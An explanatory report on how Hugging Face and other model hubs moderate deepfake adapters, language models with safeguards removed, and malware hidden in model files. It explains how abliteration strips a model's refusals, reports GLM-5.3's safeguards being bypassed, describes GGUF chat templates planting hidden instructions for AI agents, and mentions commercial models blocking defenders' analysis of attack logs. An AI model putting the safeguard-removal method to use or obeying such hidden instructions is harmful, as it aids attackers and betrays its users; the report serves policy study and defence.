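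### What Hugging Face and other hubs did

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the models. More than a week after the article appeared, Transformer, a publication about AI, found that they were still online. It also found a model made to generate sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. That model had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so it predated Civitai's ban.

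Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models it had reviewed. By 24 July the company had removed some but not all of them. It had not banned the most prolific uploaders, one of whom mentioned the archive project in their profile. Its head of communications said the team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report what they found. She did not say whether the company was searching for the remaining copies itself.

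The company's rules may have contributed to the slow response. They clearly prohibit sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, but an adapter isn't a sexual image, and its user decides what to generate. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a broader clause against content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented" and concluded that every such model they found on Hugging Face probably violated it.

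Hugging Face had applied the broader reading before, but not consistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder took down a model of the Chinese president's voice, partly because the site's terms barred impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

A year after the ban, the archive was still working. Using data up to the end of May 2026, Wang and colleagues traced 2,099 of the archive site's harmful models to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, which 424 accounts had uploaded in 942 collections. About 80% of the collections had no description or an empty one, which makes harmful models hard to recognise and report. But the accounts are few enough for staff to review them all by hand.

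Wang and colleagues also found 997 models that were no longer on Civitai but still available through the archive site. These were 12% of the 8,318 harmful models they found there, and about 4% of all those in their study. Most models in the study are unrelated to deepfakes. The researchers counted a use as harmful if any of seven hubs prohibited or restricted it, including copyrighted cartoon characters, and classed only 935 models as imitating real people. Their figures show that removed models can remain available, but not how many of the 5,000 copies from 2025 are still online.

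There is no public sign that any hub has adopted another's list of removed models. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues still recommended that hubs share hashes of removed models and notify one another of removals. Theirs is one of several proposals for a common list. In November, Hugging Face still appeared to handle models one at a time, removing one marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

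However, hubs do copy each other's models. Wang and colleagues found that hubs themselves had copied 41% of the harmful models in the study from elsewhere, and that 93% of the harmful models on one hub had come from Civitai. A hub that can import another's models could also import its removals, but it has less reason to, since removals shrink its catalogue instead of adding to it.

### Payment processors as enforcers

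Fediverse administrators isolated Gab but could not make it delete posts. Civitai's card processor had no access to Civitai's files either, but it could stop much of the site's income, and within days Civitai had agreed to remove all models of real people.

Many Civitai users had moved their work to Tensor.Art, 404 Media (2025) reported in July. That month Tensor.Art announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities, also because of pressure from payment processors (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). Administrators who wanted the same restrictions across the fediverse would have had to persuade the people running each server.

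Payment processors have this power only over services that need them. The archivists charged nothing, so they had no payments to lose. Gab stayed online after PayPal dropped it. No reports describe similar pressure on Hugging Face, where models of celebrities are a tiny part of a very large business. Inference providers may be more exposed because they sell access to models. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the harmful models on sale through two of these providers, including 151 that imitated real people.

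Cutting off payments would not have discouraged many of the people who made the models either. Hawkins and colleagues calculated that users had tipped the makers of "Celebrity" models almost 1.5 million Buzz, worth about $1,500, or roughly 50 cents for each of the 2,804 uploaders. Some makers also earned money through bounties or sales on other sites, for example, but most probably had motives besides money.

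Administrators and payment processors also answer to different people. A fediverse administrator has to keep the trust of the server's members, who can move to another server or, in a cooperative, vote on the rules. Several blocklists publish their criteria and accept appeals. A payment processor answers to its owners and business partners. Civitai was the processors' customer, so the uploaders and the people in the pictures had no standing with them. Civitai's announcement did not name the payment companies whose conditions it was meeting, and uploaders who thought those conditions unfair could not appeal to anyone.

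This lack of accountability is a serious objection to leaving such decisions to payment companies. But the alternatives had not protected the women most of the models imitated. 404 Media had been reporting on the trade since 2023, and Civitai had a form for people who wanted models of themselves removed, though victims had to find the models first. The number of models kept growing until the site's income was at risk.

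The ban removed a lot of lawful material. Civitai deleted fan art of film characters, as well as portraits suitable for children. The copies on Hugging Face included two models of Vladimir Putin, which 404 Media suggested people might want to use to mock or criticise him. The April rules had also banned some fictional subjects that involved no real person.

A ban this broad is hard to justify for images, because a moderator can distinguish a harmless portrait from a sexual one, but the case is stronger for models. An adapter made for innocent portraits can also produce pornography if someone combines it with a model built for that purpose. Civitai could not see or control what happened after a download, so it could not have allowed these adapters and still ruled out that use.

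Consent would be a better test for allowing a model of a real person than the content of its preview images. Civitai said in May 2025 that it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might allow some of these models to return. Until then, its ban applied even to people who wanted to publish a model of their own face.

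## Hugging Face's rules for models with safeguards removed

A language model that no longer refuses requests is harder to judge than an adapter that imitates one person, because its purpose is less clear. The same file can help a novelist write a villain or a criminal write malware. Hugging Face hosts thousands of such models. In 2022, its staff had to deal with a notorious language model before the company had any rules for one.

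### GPT-4chan in 2022

That summer Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, further trained GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a gathering place for the far right. He called the result GPT-4chan. He used it to run a chatbot that posted on the same board more than 30,000 times, according to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024). He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers.

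A graduate student tried the browser version four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One response was a racial slur. Another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment but was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the browser version and one-click deployment. These changes would have deterred casual visitors but left the file available to anyone who knew how to run it. The staff eventually blocked access completely, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

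Gorwa and Veale agree that models are tools, and argue that this makes them harder to moderate than posts. A moderator can judge a post by reading it, but the harm from a model depends on how people use it, and they can connect it to automated systems that spread its output widely.

Models can also store content they were trained on. GPT-J, the model Kilcher started from, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale reason that if a model readily reproduces an illegal text, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the text, and a hub that ignores a complaint about it could be liable. But a hub often cannot see a model's training data, so the problem may be discovered only after people start using the model.

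Gorwa and Veale called Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy because so many developers relied on it. They found that neither the laws on online platforms nor the laws on AI fully covered model hubs, so the hubs largely made their own rules.

### What the content policy prohibits

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presented an updated content policy with consent as a core value. The company wanted users and uploaders to settle disputes between themselves and promised to intervene "only when necessary". The current text is dated 10 April 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, part of an archive of companies' terms.

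Two clauses in Hugging Face's rules apply to hacking, both reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. One bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The other bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", which also covers malware hidden inside model files. Neither clause mentions removing safeguards.

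The second clause fits a virus better than a language model, which generates malicious code only when someone asks for it. Whether the first clause applies depends on what "designed to" means. If that phrase refers to the maker's purpose, a general-purpose model without safeguards does not break the rule, even if it writes malware well.

Elsewhere the policy does refer to what a model can do. Before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it "could be used to generate" child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas's index labels this as a duty of Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. The clauses on hacking contain no equivalent duty for malware.

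ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* describes a provision that lets Hugging Face moderate content outside its listed categories if developments in AI create new risks. The company could therefore take down models whose safeguards have been removed without adding a specific clause, but uploaders cannot tell from the policy whether it will.

### Warnings, gates and removal

Enforcement usually starts with a report from a user. When someone reports a model, the site opens a public discussion on the model's page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The uploader can respond there, and others can see how the dispute went. But anyone who wants the model can also see that it has been reported and download it before the staff decide.

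The staff can choose from several steps, listed below. Most are in the policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. The source for gating is Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, a 2023 account of how the company handles high-risk models.

| Step | Effect | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the uploader for changes | The uploader may edit the model or its description | Download the model as before if the uploader refuses |
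| Unrank the model | Fewer people come across it in trending lists and feeds | Download it from its page |
| Add a "Not For All Audiences" tag | Visitors see a warning | Click past the warning |
| Ask the uploader to gate the model | Users must request access | Download it once approved, which is automatic by default |
| Disable or remove the model | New downloads from that page stop | Use existing copies or upload them again |
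| Suspend the uploader's account | The uploader loses access to the account | Upload copies from other accounts |

Unranking resembles Mastodon's *limit* but prevents less harm, since one person who finds a hidden model can use it against many people who never visit Hugging Face.

Uploaders who disagree with a decision can email the company with their arguments and evidence, or go to a certified dispute settlement body outside the company.

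### AI Forensics' test of image tools

Hugging Face has more control over models that people use on its site. Its *Spaces* are small web apps that let visitors use a model through a browser. The model often runs on Hugging Face's own machines, in which case the company works like an inference provider and could block a harmful request as it arrives.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, investigated whether anyone was doing so. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) first examined the apps' code. On 25 June 2026, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture.

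The 3% figure covers checks that the apps' makers had written into the code, but a model can also refuse a request on its own. The researchers therefore tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it plainly to show the same person topless. Seven of the top nine complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan. Nine models are a small sample, but visitors were likely to find these first.

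Bouchaud and Semenzin also published their own image-editing Spaces to learn what people asked these tools to do. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

| Submissions | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
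| Sexual requests | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Requests to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Requests targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women made up 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests, so a ban on models of celebrities would have done little to protect most of the people in these pictures. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were real rather than AI-generated.

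They regard 73% as a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use, but this is uncertain. They deliberately recorded nothing that identified users, so a few persistent people could have sent many of the requests, rewording them after each error. People whose requests Gemini and ChatGPT have blocked also have a particular reason to try Hugging Face, while someone who wants to remove a background can use many other services. Even so, the unpromoted apps received dozens of requests for sexual images of children in one week.

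The researchers sent Hugging Face their findings before publication and included some of its feedback. They do not say what the company told them or whether it removed any Spaces. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a separate reply. Its policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent.

A week later, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can undress people in pictures. An update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that it ran the prototype on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could do this. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) explains that detecting nudity is not enough, since people can make sexual images with consent. The test must also check that the output still shows the person in the original picture. Hugging Face could run such a test on a Space whatever its maker called it.

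European law is moving in the same direction. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images without consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote that the ban would take effect on 2 December 2026 if the EU's member states formally adopted it. Because of the safeguards requirement, an app's maker could not escape responsibility by describing the app as a general image editor.

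### How people remove a model's refusals

Removing a language model's safeguards is cheap and quick. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) describes a team that used a LoRA adapter in 2024 to remove most safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Another team needed only 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had refused.

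A third method, *abliteration*, edits the parameters directly. It builds on a 2024 paper in which Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. As a model processes a request, it represents the request as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *r* that is closely linked to refusal. They then replace a layer's table of parameters, *W*, with

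*W*′ = *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*).

The edited layer can no longer add anything to the model's calculations along *r*. If the layer's output were only two numbers, with refusal along the first, the edit would change (3, 4) to (0, 4). The model stays useful because the second number, which stands for everything else it computes, is unchanged. The edit isn't specific to hacking, weapons or any other subject.

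*Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched Hugging Face for such models using words like "uncensored" and "abliterated" and found 8,608 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. The 20 modified models it tested complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some models with 14 billion parameters were as compliant as others with 70 billion, so people don't need expensive machines to run a model that rarely refuses.

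Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", the name of a popular tool for removing safeguards. That was roughly one in 450 of the site's 2.9 million models. The lower count does not show a decline since 2025, because the earlier search used more terms, including "roleplay", which people also use for models with their safeguards intact. Both counts miss models whose uploaders did not label them.

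In the 2025 study, the top 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of downloads of models with safeguards removed, so Hugging Face could affect much of the supply by reviewing a small share of accounts. Inference providers seldom offered these models. OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, listed one uncensored model among 529 in October 2025.

### GLM-5.3 and the October removal

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Z.ai had trained it to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime.

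GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested them for Anthropic and bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. When the researchers removed the safeguards, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

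They also found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the count as 50 of 410, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the contrast between the two companies' safeguards. But twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

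In early October Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised as having no safeguards and being meant for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 derivative without safeguards, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. In the uploader's own tests, that model refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

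Other accounts' models also stayed up. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative said it was built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested whether it could produce working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

It is hard to find a rule that explains these decisions. If Hugging Face removed the model because it was advertised for attacks, it should also have removed the one described as built for offensive cybersecurity. The staff may have been responding to a report about one page, as they did in 2025 when journalists sent them links to some of the models re-uploaded from Civitai. That would explain the inconsistency even if everyone at the company agrees on what the policy means.

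Anthropic's results also cast doubt on how much Hugging Face achieves by removing these derivatives. If simple techniques usually defeat the safeguards of the original GLM-5.3, deleting every derivative without safeguards would make attackers work somewhat harder, but they could still do most of the same things with the original.

### Judging a model by its design, marketing or abilities

Marketing is the easiest thing for a moderator to check. Reading a model's name and description takes minutes, and an uploader who advertises ransomware has little ground to object when the page is removed. But uploaders can change the description and keep the file. A cyberattack model could be named "Test model", as copies of Civitai's banned models were. Strict enforcement based on marketing would mainly lead uploaders to disclose less, which would also make dangerous models harder for researchers to find.

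The policy's wording suggests judging a model by what it was designed to do. This test works for a model trained on malware, because the training data reveal its purpose, but it works badly for abliteration, where the maker runs the same procedure however the result will be used. A moderator comparing two abliterated copies of GLM-5.3, one made for penetration testers and one for criminals, might find identical files.

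Testing a model's abilities avoids both problems, because neither a new name nor an innocent purpose changes what the model can do. But testing is expensive. GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3, has about 753 billion parameters, which take up roughly 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each. Hugging Face could not test three million models this way, but it could prioritize popular derivatives of the few models known to be good at hacking.

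An ability test strict enough to exclude GLM-5.3's derivatives for their hacking skill would also exclude GLM-5.3 itself and future models that defenders want. Hugging Face could instead compare each derivative with its original and act when the derivative refused far fewer dangerous requests. For GLM-5.3, this rule would penalise people who removed safeguards but not the company that published a model with weak ones.

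GitHub, Microsoft's site for hosting software code, pays more attention to how people use a tool. It allows security tools that can serve both attackers and defenders, and assumes that people publish them in good faith. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict a particular copy to disrupt an ongoing attack. This rule is sensible for code that attackers fetch from GitHub during an attack, but it would help less with a language model, because an attacker who has downloaded one no longer needs the hub.

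### The dispute over mass distribution

Some security experts object to hosting these models. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey acknowledged to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but said there was a gap between that and distributing the results to everyone. He called the hosted models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, warned that anyone, whatever their intentions, could now get capabilities close to those of the best models.

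This argument depends on how many more people would attack if it took less effort. Someone who wants to try extortion may be able to install a model whose safeguards are already removed, but not to remove them from a model with 753 billion parameters. Fediverse administrators who block a server make harassment less convenient, though not impossible. A hub can likewise make attacks harder for the least skilled users, who are probably the most numerous.

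Open models are also becoming more capable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A hosting policy that did little harm when open models were bad at hacking may do more harm now.

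Developers who defend access to these models deny that a model without refusals is a weapon. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the Heretic tool, calls safety training "censorship" and says removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". Refusals also hinder legitimate work, such as studying malware or writing violent fiction, and researchers need modified models to learn how refusal works. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

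Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. His finding counts as evidence, but it is limited because attackers do not announce which model they used, developers have no records of models run on private machines, and a few weeks is a short time to plan, carry out and investigate an attack.

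An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should focus on securing computer systems instead. Better security is worth having either way, but hospitals and small companies are slow to fix known flaws. Slowing the spread of capable models by even a few months would give them more time, but it would also delay defenders who rely on open models.

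### Hugging Face's own use of GLM-5.2

Hugging Face needed such a model itself in July 2026. An attacker used an autonomous AI agent to break into its systems and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company cut off the attacker and then had to analyze its logs to find out what had happened.

SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone preparing one. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on infrastructure they controlled, so they did not have to send out logs that might have exposed the company's data.

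This is good evidence that defenders need models that will handle attack material, perhaps at short notice, but weaker evidence for hosting derivatives with their safeguards removed. SiliconANGLE describes the model as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, not as a modified copy. A model with carefully targeted safeguards might also have analysed the logs while refusing to write new malware.

Vetted access could meet some of the need. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night may not have vetted access, and even if it did, it might not want to send its logs to an outside company. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

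Gating with manual approval would be a compromise for models without safeguards. Security teams and researchers could apply in advance, keep a copy on their own machines and use it in an emergency. Someone would have to check thousands of applicants, and an approved user could still leak the file.

### What Nvidia's purchase changes

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but the purchase has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. Hugging Face therefore remains responsible for its own moderation, and it was still under its existing owners when it decided how to treat GLM-5.3 derivatives in October.

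In its announcement, Nvidia promised to keep the site open to every model builder and not to require its own chips. It also offered to help improve safety and model evaluation, but did not mention the content policy or models without safeguards. More money and computing power could make the ability tests described above affordable. Nvidia earns money when people run open models on its chips, which gives it a reason to keep the catalogue large.

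The purchase would also create a conflict of interest. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face and is the largest contributor of open models and data there. If it owned the site, its staff would decide whether to remove competitors' models. Deleting derivatives of GLM-5.3 could be right on safety grounds and still look like an attempt to weaken a rival, especially if Nvidia did not explain why it had left similar models up.

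According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the US Justice Department is examining whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Gorwa and Veale had seen this concentration of distribution in one company as a possible advantage for regulators, who could use it to influence much of the supply of open models.

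## Scanning model files for malware

Hubs and users already share warnings about one kind of harmful upload, malware that targets the people who download it. For example, someone who downloads a chatbot may also get a program that steals their saved passwords. Hugging Face and several security companies scan uploads for malware, and Hugging Face shows the companies' findings to visitors before they download anything.

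### Why a model file can run code

Some file formats can carry malware alongside a model's parameters, which are only numbers and harmless by themselves. Many models built in Python use *pickle*, the language's standard format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and the computer carries them out when someone opens the file. These instructions can include commands that have nothing to do with the model. The user may notice nothing wrong, because the model still works.

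Other formats share this weakness. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the security company JFrog gives the example of Keras, a library that lets people put custom code inside a model.

Hugging Face introduced the *safetensors* format so that people could share models without this risk. A safetensors file lists the name, size and position of each table of parameters, followed by the numbers. The software that opens the file reads the numbers without running any code from it. It also rejects the file unless the listed tables fill it exactly, which leaves no room for a hidden program, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

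Safetensors does not protect people from other files on a model's page. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a page that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copied its description almost word for word, and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). The page was among the site's top trending pages until Hugging Face removed it. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated this number to make the page look trustworthy.

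People who run models on their own computers often use another format, GGUF. A GGUF file includes a *chat template*, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Software such as llama.cpp runs the template in a restricted environment, so the template cannot take over the computer directly, but it can add instructions that the user never sees, and the model may follow them. Safetensors models come with the same kind of template in a separate file, so switching to that format does not remove this risk.

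### How Hugging Face and outside companies scan uploads

Hugging Face starts a malware scan whenever someone adds or changes a file. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a badge that marks each file as safe or infected, and a warning that visitors see if any file on the page looks unsafe. The company advises the owner to remove the suspicious file but does not automatically delete it. On *malicious-models-repo*, a test page by the user nono31, the warning "This model has 6 files scanned as unsafe" appears above a list that still includes all six files.

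Several scanners contribute to these results:

- **ClamAV** is an open-source antivirus program. Cisco provides the scanning and says it covers every public file uploaded to Hugging Face.
- **Picklescan**, which Hugging Face built with Microsoft, looks for dangerous functions in pickle files.
- **Guardian**, from the company Protect AI, looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats. The partnership began in October 2024, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*.
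- **JFrog's scanner** examines any code it finds in a model and tries to establish whether the code is malicious.
- **VirusTotal**, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, joined in October 2025. When it detects a threat, Hugging Face links to its public report (VirusTotal, 2025).

In July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation still listed Protect AI and JFrog as partners, and the company invites other security companies to supply results. Hugging Face also uploads files from its pages to VirusTotal, where researchers with a subscription can examine them, as HiddenLayer noted that summer. Other companies scan the site without being part of its warning system. Socket, for example, publishes alerts about Hugging Face models on its own website.

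These companies compete for customers, but each gains from finding malware because the discovery advertises its products. Hugging Face gets more scanning than it could easily do alone.

### The scan of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes security research under the name Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, which together took up 2.56 petabytes (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

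Düzgün found five malicious repositories from two uploaders, about one in every 45,000 repositories with GGUF files. All five advertised models as uncensored. Two contained a Windows trojan that could let an attacker control the computer, steal passwords and cryptocurrency, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. The other three tried to make AI agents download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its effects are unknown.

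The five had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the report itself explains that this figure counts downloads, not people. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that either trojan model could infect a computer only if the user loaded it and then ran a command that it printed in its replies. For the other three, an agent had to obey the hidden instructions and have permission to carry them out. The number of infected computers is unknown.

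All five repositories were still online when Düzgün published the report on 27 November. Faisal reports that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day for breaking its content policy. The earliest had been up for about a week. The download count had reached 2,807 by then, though some of the later downloads may have come from researchers investigating the report.

Removal from Hugging Face did not promptly lead to removal from Ollama, a program for running models that has its own online library. The trojan campaign had been confirmed and a list of file hashes published, but on 29 November Cornelißen still found one of the files on Ollama, on a page showing 173 downloads. Cornelißen identified the file without downloading it, because Ollama listed a hash that matched one in Düzgün's report. Ollama could have made the same comparison as soon as the report appeared.

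### Why people cooperate against malware

The person who downloads malware is its first victim and wants to be warned, much as fediverse administrators want alerts about spam. Hugging Face does not always have to delete a file to prevent harm, because a clear warning will deter most people who only wanted a working model.

People who already have a copy will usually help too. Cornelißen advises them to search their computers, servers and company archives for the hashes in Düzgün's report, since a hash search also finds renamed copies. Anyone who finds a match has good reason to stop using the file. Düzgün also released a free tool that can remove the malicious parts of a GGUF file without changing the model's parameters, so users can keep the model they wanted.

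The test for malware is also fairly clear, namely whether a file does something that its user did not request and would not want. The three models aimed at AI agents met this test even though the final script was missing, because they hid instructions from the user. An investigator can apply the test without deciding whether people should have access to uncensored models.

Few people defend malware, and disputes about it are often easy to settle. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, someone reported a suspicious GGUF file. Its owner explained that the file was only 44 bytes long and demonstrated a software flaw for other researchers, with instructions for fixing it. The person who reported it replied, "My mistake." Both wanted to keep malware off the site and disagreed only about whether this file was malware.

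### False alarms and missed files

Scanners flag far more models than anyone has shown to be malicious. By May 2026, Protect AI had scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, roughly 1.3% of those examined (The Next Web, 2026). Many of these issues may be harmless, because code inside a model is not always malicious, as Hugging Face notes. In 2024, JFrog found about 100 uploads that ran hidden actions when loaded. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users (*Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, Ars Technica, republished by l33tdawg, 2024).

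JFrog claims that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false alarms that other scanners raise on Hugging Face. This is the company's figure for its own product, and a scanner can raise fewer false alarms while missing real attacks. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* acknowledges that JFrog's scanner and Hugging Face's labels each sometimes flag a model that the other does not.

A false alarm usually does the uploader little harm. In *About unsafe file on hugging face*, Harsh12 asked whether Hugging Face might close their account after a scanner marked a file in their recommendation model as unsafe. According to the reply, the label was only a warning to users and the owner. Wrongly blocking a fediverse server can do more harm, because its members may lose their connections to people on other servers. But users may learn to ignore warnings if harmless models often carry them.

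Missed malware is a more serious problem. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the five malicious repositories in Düzgün's tests. File size may be part of the reason. Hugging Face promised on its scanning page in July to check every file, but Cornelißen reports that by late November the documentation limited malware scans to files under 2 gigabytes. A user had already asked about this in a forum thread, *ClamAV*, after discovering that the antivirus program could not handle larger files. One of the two trojan models had 9 billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

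Some scanners, such as Picklescan, also rely on a blacklist of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs describes how researchers at another company, Checkmarx, found functions that could run code but were not on Picklescan's list. Shared blocklists have a similar problem, since they cannot include a server nobody has reported. ReversingLabs itself found malicious pickle files that Picklescan could not scan properly because they were damaged.

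The uploader published the two trojan models on 22 and 24 November but added the part that prompted users to start the trojan only on 26 November. Someone who had approved the original chat template would have needed to check it again. Cornelißen recommends that organisations record the hash of a version they have checked and use only that version, but notes that a matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, not that it is safe.

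Outside researchers can make up for some of these failures. On 24 November 2026, JFrog discovered that an AI agent had published models designed to steal login details. One of the models had no warning from Hugging Face, but Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day. JFrog found no sign of real victims, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

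Attackers can also spread malware without model files. In December, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that thousands of fake game-cheat pages on Hugging Face and GitHub were steering visitors towards password-stealing software. Even a perfect model scanner would not stop someone from following a link on such a page.

Düzgün's result therefore does not prove that the other 3.27 million repositories are safe. The scan looked for particular kinds of attack in GGUF files. A developer could also train a model to write insecure code in certain situations, and the file would contain no malicious program for a scanner to find.

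### Harm to the downloader and harm to others

Suppose a derivative model has been altered to help write ransomware, but contains no hidden program and works exactly as described. A malware scanner would correctly report that the file is safe to open. The danger is to a hospital or business that could be attacked with the ransomware, and whose staff may never have visited a model hub.

Warnings work badly against this kind of harm. A notice that a model will write ransomware deters people who would not have misused it anyway, and criminals learn from it that the model does what they want. People who already have copies have no reason to find and delete them. A tool also cannot remove the model's ability to write malicious code and leave the rest unchanged, because that ability is in the model's parameters along with its ability to write ordinary code.

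More accurate tests would not settle the dispute over such a model either, because its defenders and critics can agree on what it does and still disagree about whether a hub should host it.

This difference helps explain why Hugging Face dealt with the five malicious repositories faster and more consistently than it dealt with models of real people or models without safeguards. A malware scan would give the company no reason to remove the models Stokel-Walker found, which lack safeguards.

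Removing uncensored models from a hub could expose some users to more malware, because people who want one might look for it on sites that scan uploads less thoroughly, where a trojan could stay available for longer. That is an argument for keeping these models on a hub with good scanners, but it considers only the people who download them. Scanning the files does not protect a business from a ransomware attacker who uses one of the models.

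## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Fediverse administrators and model hub staff can refuse to carry something, but they cannot make anyone else refuse it. How much a refusal achieves depends on whether the harm can still reach its victims through other hosts.

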